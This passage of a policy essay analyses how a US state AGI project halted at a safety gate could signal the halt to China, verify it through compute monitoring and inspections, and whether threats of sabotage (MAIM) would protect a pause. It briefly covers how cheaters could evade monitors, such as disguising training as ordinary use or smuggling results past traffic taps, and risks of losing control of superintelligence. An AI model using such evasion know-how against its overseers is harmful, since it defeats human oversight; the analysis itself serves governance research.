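A public announcement puts the government's reputation at stake before the largest audience, but it also tells every other competitor that the leader has stopped. A private message to the rival avoids alerting the others. War on the Rocks' *The Blessings of Secrecy* notes that secret channels allow talks that would cause controversy at home if made public. However, Patell and Guest count private assurances as "cheap talk", because a government loses nothing by making them, whether or not it means them.

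Some scholars disagree. The political scientist Eric Min describes recent research arguing that private signals can put a state's reputation at risk as much as public ones. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo use case studies of Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan to argue that even secret military action can convey a state's intentions. O'Rourke's review of their work, *Article Review 76* (2017), lists the three features that they think make such signals believable: the resources a state spends, the risk of escalation it accepts, and the political danger to its leader at home.

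These features do not carry over well to a halt. A state that halts mainly gives up time, and its rival cannot see whether it has really done so. Stopping does not obviously raise the risk of escalation. The political danger would be greater for an honest president than for a liar, which is the reverse of what a costly signal requires. A president who secretly told Beijing that the American program had stopped would give it the means to cause a scandal. A president who had lied could survive the scandal by revealing the trick, but one who had told the truth could not. O'Rourke also asks how a target knows that a secret act is meant as a message. A rival would probably not interpret an unexplained silence at a data center as one, so the government would need to say something.

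Instead of announcing a halt, a government could let the rival's spies discover it. Intelligence services may trust a secret they think they have stolen more than one their opponent hands over. Quek recounts that shortly before Khrushchev proposed a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis, he received three such reports: American forces had gone on higher alert, Washington had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties, and an American journalist had let slip to Soviet agents that an intervention in Cuba was close. A real halt would leave comparable traces, such as canceled contracts and engineers on leave, and the government could take less trouble to hide them.

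Planting a leak is riskier. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently fed the Soviet Union misleading information about stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The information probably contained enough truth to show that stealth worked, but not enough to help the Soviets defeat it. Chinese intelligence would know such stories. If it discovered that Washington had planted the news of a halt, it might take the real halt for a trick.

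The stealth case also suggests a way to show that a safety gate has been triggered without revealing too much. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can reveal what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data. A state AGI project could similarly give China the test its model failed, but withhold the model and the detailed results. Chinese engineers could run the test on their own systems, which would be more persuasive than an American warning. According to the published summary of Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary might struggle to counter it. A safety test meets the first condition if the project can write another. It may not meet the second, because Chinese developers could train a model to pass the test without removing the flaw.

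### A six-month halt that one rival should know about

Suppose a classified American project fails a safety gate and stops for six months. The president wants China to know, hoping it will slow down too, but doesn't want to encourage other countries to catch up or give critics at home a chance to demand a restart.

This rules out a public announcement and a leak to the press. A leak through a suspected Chinese agent might reach Beijing and no one else, but the president could not use it to make an offer or answer questions. Sending an envoy with a private message and supporting evidence would be better.

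The message could tell China in advance what its satellites would show. For example, it could say that the main site would shut down for ten days from a given date, then run at a third of its normal power for safety research. China could check this without an inspector, and would be less likely to mistake the later activity for a breach. The envoy could also hand over the failed test.

The project would still need to give up something it would need if it were secretly continuing. Sending a third of its chips abroad would be hard to hide from other countries. It could instead send away some of the high-speed network switches that let thousands of chips train one model together. The switches take up much less space, and the remaining chips could still run smaller safety experiments. The project could cheat by buying replacements, but the purchases might expose it.

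In the earlier calculation, China starts at even odds and needs to be 80 percent sure. If the predicted shutdown and the shared test are each 1.5 times as likely from an honest government as from a cheating one, and the surrendered equipment is twice as likely, the combined ratio is 4.5, which would raise China's confidence to about 82 percent. This is too optimistic because it treats the three signals as independent, when a state with a large hidden site could send all of them. The package would work best if China already had a good estimate of the number of American chips and knew where most of them were.

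Officials would also have to be careful about what they said in public. *Costly Concealment* (2022) uses a formal model to argue that a state can reassure a rival simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, because a hostile state would find that story a burden to maintain. A president who privately told Beijing that the project had stopped but boasted on television about racing ahead would lose this benefit and show Beijing how readily the government misled people. Saying nothing in public about the project's pace would be safer.

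The message could also backfire by encouraging China to speed up, so the president should send it only if China seems more likely to slow down. The envoy could ask for a visible response within three months, such as a drop in power use at a known Chinese site. If China gave none, the president would have to decide whether to continue the halt alone. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, 59 percent of the gap would remain at that point.

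## Mutual monitoring and what it costs

If China agreed to stop as well, the two governments could inspect each other's data centers instead of guessing from satellite images. Countries already do something similar with nuclear material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states under the nonproliferation treaties declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. International inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance.

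Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, because the most advanced systems need so much of it. Governments could control where chips go, change how manufacturers design them, or both.

### Two plans for a checked halt

The most detailed draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models already exceed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.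 Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, and they expect that the agreement might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast, would let AI advance further. In this scenario the two countries make a deal in 2029, raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains the checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to "whitesites", secure data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect.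 According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors put the plan's chance of happening at 3 to 15 percent.

A halt at a safety gate would be much smaller than either plan, since it might stop two programs for months instead of the whole world for years. It would still need many of the same checks, and the governments could not develop most of them once the gate had triggered a halt.

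### What each check can show

Counting chips is the easiest first step. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so governments could track new ones from the factory and trace many older ones through sales records. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and set up cameras to make sure none left.

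Even an imperfect chip count would slow down a cheat. In the earlier example, a follower using all its chips erases a six-month lead in 12 months. If it used only a hidden 1.5 percent of them, its own research would run at about 12 percent of normal speed, and by Gan's formula it would catch up in about 26 months. This assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and that the hidden program could still copy the leader's work as fast as before. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden program of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But chip counts will become less useful as algorithms improve. Alexander concedes that this kind of deal becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous model on an ordinary university lab's hardware.

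Counting chips also doesn't show whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Training normally requires servers to exchange very large updates, while running a finished model mostly moves text, so one proposal is to limit how fast servers can communicate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes of such checks would probably be ineffective, because some kinds of training need much less communication than others. Inspectors could also tap the cables to record the traffic and later test whether it matched the work the operator had declared.

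Devices inside the chips could do some of this automatically. For example, a chip could hold a secret key and use it to answer timed signals from a trusted server. If the answer came back within two thousandths of a second, the chip could be no more than 300 kilometers from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only if nobody extracts the key and answers from another machine. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 would require controlled American chips to have some form of location check, according to a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai. The bills aim to keep chips out of countries such as China, so Beijing would hardly regard these checks as neutral. A mutual agreement would need devices that both sides had examined, in Chinese chips as well as American ones.

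A more ambitious design, called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would enclose the chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks each job against agreed rules. The two countries could later change the rules without replacing the chip. Plan A would go further by eventually letting either the United States or China stop the chips at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This would make a halt very easy to enforce, but a government would hesitate to let its rival switch off systems that its own armed forces might need. Such devices would also take years to build and install, so they could not help with a halt in 2027.

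None of these checks would reveal researchers developing better algorithms on paper, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had difficulty questioning even American companies that had agreed to cooperate. One of its employees recounts in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to show in advance why each question mattered to safety, and that lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. Foreign inspectors questioning the staff of a classified project would probably learn less, and the staff would risk prison if they said too much.

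| Check | What it can show | Ready in late 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a state has, and where | Yes, with permission | Chips that left the factory before tracking began |
| Inspecting declared data centers | Whether chips stay in place | Yes, with permission | What the chips are computing |
| Recording data traffic | Whether the declared work matches the real work | Designs and prototypes | Training disguised as ordinary use |
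| Devices in chips | Location and, later, permitted uses | Partly | Tampering, and older chips without the devices |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research, and the reasons for a halt | Yes, with permission | Fear, coaching and secrecy laws |

Estimates vary on how long the missing pieces would take. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander says the technology for Plan A's data centers is one to two years away. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers. But Friedman points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started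 or not on track.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

The checks do not have to be perfect. Gan uses a simple game to work out how good they must be and how much two rivals would be willing to pay for them. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If one country advances while the other stays paused, the first gets T = 3.2 and the second gets S = 0.6. Each gets C = 2.5 if both pause and R = 1.0 if both race.

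Without monitoring, both countries race and each gets 1.0. Suppose instead that they agree on checks that would turn up an average of m findings a month if one of them cheated, and both pay for the checks in advance. If one country then attempts a breakout, the other has a response window of w months to discover it. If it discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheater faces an ordinary race and gets R. Otherwise, the cheater gets T.

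The chance that a cheat escapes notice for w months is e^(−mw). Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, the checks need to produce only 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. At that rate they would catch a breakout in time in 32 percent of cases, which is enough because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

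Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R, or 1.5. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, the most it will accept is

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which allows up to 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the necessary checks would lower each country's payoff by 0.86, leaving it with 1.64, still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The agreement works as long as the response window is at least 6.9 months.

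Two rivals who distrust each other might want to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, which would take six times as much monitoring. That would cost each about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. The price of each unit of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent to bring the cost down to the agreement's value. Chip counts could help by lengthening the response window. If a cheat with few hidden chips needed 26 months instead of 12, the monitoring needed for any given level of certainty would fall by more than half.

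Monitoring also cannot make the two countries trust each other. In Gan's game, each country still does best by racing if it expects the other to race, even after both have signed and paid. The game assumes that every finding is true, but inspectors looking for rare cheating would probably raise some false alarms, and one of these could end a halt that both countries were observing.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

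In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after a year of compliance each could do research twice as fast if it cheated. The gap between them hasn't changed, but the follower could now close it in 8.6 months instead of 12. The leader has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | What each country has left (a race pays 1.0) |
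|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

With these values, cooperation holds until month 18.9. After that, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8, by which time a breakout could no longer succeed before the planned end of the 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

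A slow restart also uses up the response window. If the leader needed one month to get its program running again, the agreement would last until month 14.8, and if it needed two months, until month 10.9. Some measures that would make a one-sided halt more believable, such as sending the project's network switches abroad, would also delay its response to a breakout.

Safety research can extend the agreement. Gan considers a version in which both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and check that promise. Based on a risk reduction from the simulations, Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. The extra checks would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still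 last longer if they added less than 27 percent.

The countries could also stop adding chips. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze on chips would keep it from shrinking. But each country would give up the faster restart that a growing stock of chips would bring, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was secretly buying chips.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Still, a halt of six months to a year would fit within the limit in most of these cases. The five-year pause in Plan A would need a much lower monitoring cost, a chip freeze or some other safeguard.

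### Why near-equals have less time

A wide lead gives the leader time to react, especially to a follower that mostly copies it. A follower with more chips of its own slows down less when the leader stops. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original price the two countries would never reach an agreement. At half that price they could reach one, because the shortest workable window would fall to about 3.4 months.

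China may be somewhere in between. On the earlier estimate of its computing power, it would catch up in about nine months, and cooperation would last only until month 8. A one-year joint halt would therefore need cheaper checks than Gan assumes.

If the two programs were level, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating side ahead. In Gan's analysis, cooperation also depends on how large a lead would be decisive. It could last until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage required 12 months' worth of progress, but no agreement would be possible if six months' worth were enough.

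Gan's model shows the same problem when the stakes are unequal. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control over advanced AI instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail after month 2.9. Friedman makes a similar argument about Plan A, which would give Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up. Washington would be most likely to reject the terms most likely to attract Beijing, but a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

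### A threat to restart that the rival believes

Monitoring deters cheating only if the country that discovers a breakout would restart. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But restarting also raises the chance of catastrophe. If that chance passed the 53 percent threshold mentioned earlier, the honest country would do better to stay paused, and its rival could cheat without fear of a restart, however good the monitoring was.

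This is especially awkward for a project that has halted at a safety gate, because its government would be threatening to resume training a system it has just declared too dangerous to keep training. More convincing evidence of danger would make its rival less likely to believe the threat.

Gan tests this by replacing the assumed risks with those from the simulations, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. For the first 6.1 months, the threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research then makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but rising monitoring costs end the agreement in month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable at once, but the countries gain so little by stopping that the agreement fails almost immediately. With monitoring costs halved, it lasts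 until month 5.3.

A government could prepare a less dangerous response that it would be willing to carry out, which would be more useful than a stronger threat it would not act on. It might keep an older model that passed its gate and restart from there, or agree in advance on trade penalties, which require no training. It could also finish repairing the flaw before the halt was due to end. Gan's model allows only a full restart, so it cannot show how well these alternatives would work.

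### What inspectors might give away

Gan's cost of monitoring covers money and labor, not the secrets that inspection reveals. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspection exposes such secrets. As Gan summarizes their view, the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

Inspectors of a state AGI project might learn where its chips are, how its engineers train models and what its best system can do. An enemy could use the chip locations to plan an attack and the training methods to catch up. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own draft agreement. A rough way to include this risk in Gan's game is to count lost secrets as part of the cost of monitoring. If they raised that cost by more than about three quarters, the two countries would not sign. The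 country with more to hide would effectively decide how much inspection was possible.

Much of this loss is deliberate under Plan A. Apart from model weights, customer data and a few other things, anything one AI researcher could see would be visible to everyone. Outsiders could then spot dangerous work without knowing in advance what to ask. But *Total research transparency would be nice* acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A president who had started a state project to win the race would find those terms very hard to accept.

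Engineers have proposed ways to check a data center without seeing everything inside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one based on hashes, which are short codes that work like fingerprints of data. Anyone who changes the data later gets a different code, but nobody can work out the data from the code. The check has four steps:

1. Taps on every cable between the data center and the outside world compute hashes of the traffic.
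2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, and the auditors keep only the hashes.
3. The auditors later pick some of the hashes and ask for the matching data.
4. The operator sends that data to a sealed facility, which checks that it matches and that the work followed the rules.

The auditors would learn whether the work had passed, but not what was in the data. They would need to examine only a small sample. If one job in 1,000 broke the rules, auditors who checked 3,000 jobs at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The operator might still try to smuggle out results in ways the hashes could not capture, so the design includes a gateway device to remove such hidden signals.

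*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that such a system need not make all cheating physically impossible. A state that has signed an agreement wants to keep any cheating secret, so a high enough chance of discovery can deter it. Gan's game relies on the same idea. However, a state that expected a decisive advantage might accept a much higher chance of discovery than the game assumes.

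These designs could reduce the loss of secrets considerably, but Friedman notes that the two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. The taps can check only the cables that inspectors know about.

Classified sites are harder to monitor. In an online discussion of *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians …*, one commenter objected that inspectors could not enter them and that national security agencies would resist giving up that protection. Another replied that governments could keep large numbers of AI chips out of such sites. A state AGI project would then have to train its models in a declared data center and keep only a small part of its work secret. Its designers would have to choose this arrangement before construction,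 because moving thousands of chips out of a secret base after a safety gate had triggered a halt would take time and reveal the base.

Even with full visibility, the two governments would have to decide how to respond to what they saw. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but not how they would make those decisions. They could agree on every fact about a halted model and still disagree about whether it was safe to restart. Alexander gives reasons to worry about how long any arrangement would survive such disputes. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had disrupted it, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously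 impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington for three days in September 2026. Afterward, their governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts still considered the new working groups important.

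*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments describing the AI agreement in nearly the same words. They would exchange views on "risks and benefits" and set up the channel. The quoted passages do not mention inspections or limits on training. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A failed safety gate might count as an incident, but neither government has said so.

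*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news service Sputnik, reported on November 11 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a US-China dialogue on AI was under way. The launch itself was the reported result of the November meetings. It gave the two countries a place to discuss monitoring, which falls far short of an agreement to allow it.

The think tank IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for periods when AI capabilities are growing quickly. Friedman also favors starting small, with notifications, limited access to each side's declared civilian data centers, and shared tests for specific dangers. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States should regulate AI at home first and then invite China to match it. This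 order would suit a safety gate, which begins as one country's rule, but the first halt might then start before China had agreed to anything.

The two governments could test the easiest checks long before then. Each could declare one civilian data center and let the other's inspectors count the chips, install cameras and try out network traffic taps for a few months. Mistakes would do little harm because neither country would be relying on the results, and engineers would learn how often the equipment raised false alarms. If an American gate were triggered in 2027 without such a trial, Washington might be able to tell Beijing within hours, but the two countries could then spend months arguing about which buildings to inspect.

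## Whether threats of sabotage would protect a pause

A government that halts at a safety gate could try to hold its rival back by threatening to disable the rival's project if it kept advancing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for such threats and calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The threats were mainly meant to stop any state from using AI to dominate the others, and they would be less effective at protecting a state that has stopped for safety.

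### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no great power would stand by while a rival pulled far ahead in AI, because a rival that built superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. A lead of a few months may mean little now, but it could become overwhelming if AI systems took over all AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

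The argument also requires that states can see and disrupt such a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax. A state could therefore threaten responses escalating from covert disruption to open force, and a rival that expected to lose its project would not bid for dominance.

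Mutual assured destruction, which MAIM's name recalls, relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage its rival's project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. The difference matters to a government planning a halt. If states will threaten each other anyway, the government gets whatever protection the threats offer without doing anything, but otherwise it has to build up the threat itself before its safety gate triggers a halt. So far there is little sign of such threats, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, asks why nobody has yet seen sabotage or threats of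 it, beyond export controls. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

### What the threats would do to a halt

The most obvious benefit of threatening sabotage would be to hold the rival back while the project was halted. The halting government would keep more of its lead, so it could halt for longer.

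A threat from the rival could also help by making continuing less attractive. In the earlier worked example, a project that continued had a 90 percent chance of arriving first, and halting was better if it left the project more than a 52.5 percent chance. If the danger of sabotage cut the 90 percent to 60, that threshold would fall to 35 percent. But this works only if the rival would leave a halted project alone. A rival that thought the halt was a trick, or saw new chips arriving at the site, might attack anyway.

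Other effects of these threats would work against the halt. Both states would have reason to hide their projects, protect them against attack, or rush to finish before an attack came. The halted state's own threats might also weaken. Some sabotage would depend on hacking, and AI models are increasingly good at that. A halted project would be relying on older models while its rival's defenses improved, and the model that failed the gate might be the one most capable of hacking.

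A state that pauses could also lose standing to make the threat. Suppose an American project stops six months ahead of China's. For most of the halt, the United States would be threatening to attack China for building systems that the United States had already built. It could reply that its own failed test showed that such systems endanger everyone, but this would persuade China only if China believed the test.

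### How likely disruption has to be

Suppose the rival would gain G by advancing undisturbed and lose L if the other state disrupted its project, both measured against staying where it is. Let q be the chance that the threatening state detects the advance and succeeds in disrupting it. Advancing is then worth

(1 − q)G − qL.

The threat deters the rival only if this is negative, which means that

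q > G/(G + L).

If the gain is three times the loss, q has to exceed 75 percent for the threat to work. A state with an 80 percent chance of detecting the advance and an 80 percent chance of then disrupting it has a q of only 64 percent, so its threat fails.

| Rival's gain from advancing | q needed to deter it | Detection and disruption each needed, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Half the loss | 33% | 58% |
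| Equal to the loss | 50% | 71% |
| Three times the loss | 75% | 87% |
| Ten times the loss | 91% | 95% |

A halt makes deterrence harder because it raises G. A follower six months behind a moving leader may gain little from one more model, but if the leader has stopped, the follower could take first place. If G equalled the loss before the halt and tripled during it, a q of 64 percent would deter the follower before the halt but not during it.

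Nuclear deterrence easily meets the same kind of condition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If retaliation would cause a loss of 100 and the strike had a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to exceed 900, before counting the cost of the strike itself. For an AI project with a potential loss of 100 and a q of 64 percent, a prize of 178 would be enough. The paper argues that an AGI race has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation because the winner would dominate the loser completely. MAIM tries to solve this by acting before anyone wins, but losing a training run is a much smaller punishment than losing cities.

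The condition also assumes that the rival loses nothing by halting. In a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state that halts loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, since it gives up the program either way. If the rival loses S by halting, q has to exceed (G + S)/(G + L). If G is three times L and S is half of L, the threshold rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. If S is as large as L, no threat is enough, because q would have to exceed 100 percent.

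This is a strong objection to using MAIM to prevent superintelligence permanently. It is a weaker objection to using MAIM to protect a six-month pause, because a rival that waits keeps its models, chips and staff and can start again afterward.

### Red lines and what a state can see

A threat needs a red line, a point beyond which the threatening state will act. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this would leave almost no margin for error, because those systems might produce decisive advances before anyone could respond.

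Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, the process would take months or years. They also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They say governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks, and that a mild early response could warn a rival that had misunderstood.

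The level the leader had reached when it halted is one natural red line. The leader could threaten sabotage if the rival tried to go beyond it. This is easier to justify than a vaguer line, because the leader has accepted the same limit itself. But it lets the rival close the whole gap first. In the earlier example, with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, the follower could advance for a year without crossing the line. The threat would then protect the leader from being overtaken but would not preserve its lead.

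MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. A state can monitor both more easily than it can judge a model's abilities. But the halting government could hardly threaten China over new data centers while it kept buying chips for its own restart. It would probably have to freeze its own stock of chips too, and in Gan's model that makes a one-sided halt much more damaging to the state that halts.

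Detecting violations is a harder problem to fix than the wording of a red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is more difficult than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. New training methods would be especially hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. It could instead demand inspections by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would be closer to blackmail.

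Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI programs, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but it offers little reassurance to a government that has stopped and is relying on detection to protect it.

Monitoring is much less likely to expose a fast advance in time. In the earlier monitoring example, checks that produced 0.032 findings a month had a 32 percent chance of exposing a breakout within a year. If the decisive step took only two months, the same checks would have about a 6 percent chance of exposing it in time. To raise that chance to 80 percent, they would need to produce 0.8 findings a month, 25 times as many.

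Wildeford and Delaney also expect computing to become more dispersed, which would make a project harder to find and disable. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, suggested that states that valued the stability of mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing power in central sites. Dispersal should also matter less during a short halt. In the earlier example, a follower with only 1.5 percent of its chips hidden needed about 26 months to catch up, so a few secret sites would not threaten a six-month pause unless they had far more chips than that. The larger problem is a lawful network of ordinary data centers that could work together on one training run.

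### Sabotage as a way to gain time

Even a successful attack might not end a project. Its engineers could return to a saved copy of the model, rebuild what they had lost or move the work elsewhere. MIRI's essay gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program but probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The essay also reports that in exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, each side often covertly sabotaged the other's AI project, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. The exercises were few, and players may not behave as governments would.

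Mazarr, restating the earlier RAND commentary, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Delaying a rival by a few months is close to failure for a state trying to prevent superintelligence forever, but it may be all that a state needs if it has halted for six months to repair a model. In the example, sabotage that stopped the follower completely for three months would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 15. By Gan's formula, a follower that permanently lost half its chips would still catch up in about 14 months, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader.

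But if the damage is temporary, L is small and the threat is a weak deterrent. A rival might reasonably decide to advance and accept occasional setbacks. The halting state would then have to carry out its threat, perhaps more than once, to get the delay it needed. Its pause would depend on a campaign of sabotage against a nuclear-armed country, which is a much worse prospect than a threat it never had to use.

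Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would help even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project, and its refusal of talks and inspections would reveal its intentions. Both effects could slow it somewhat. But they might not help a government much during a short halt, since the rival could have built its defenses beforehand.

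### Whether the halted state would attack

Deterrence has a second condition, which is that the threatening state must prefer attacking to yielding. Suppose that letting the rival advance would cost it Y, that an attack would succeed with probability s, and that the attack would start a war costing W with probability e. Attacking is better only if

sY > eW.

If war would be ten times as bad as yielding, and the attack had an 80 percent chance of success, the state should attack only if the chance of war were below 8 percent. A rival that thought the chance was above 8 percent could ignore the threat.

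Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk sabotaging an American AI project. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American position to show that vague threats can deter. If they are right, the American threat should also deter China from sabotaging an American project. The United States would face a similar danger if it attacked a Chinese one.

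Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND commentary as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, so disrupting it would be self-defense. They also expect international norms to change as governments recognize the danger. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond.

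Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Still, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

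Early in the halt, the rival is still months behind the leader, so Y is small and an attack would be out of proportion. The leader's threat becomes believable only as the rival catches up, when there may be little time left to carry it out.

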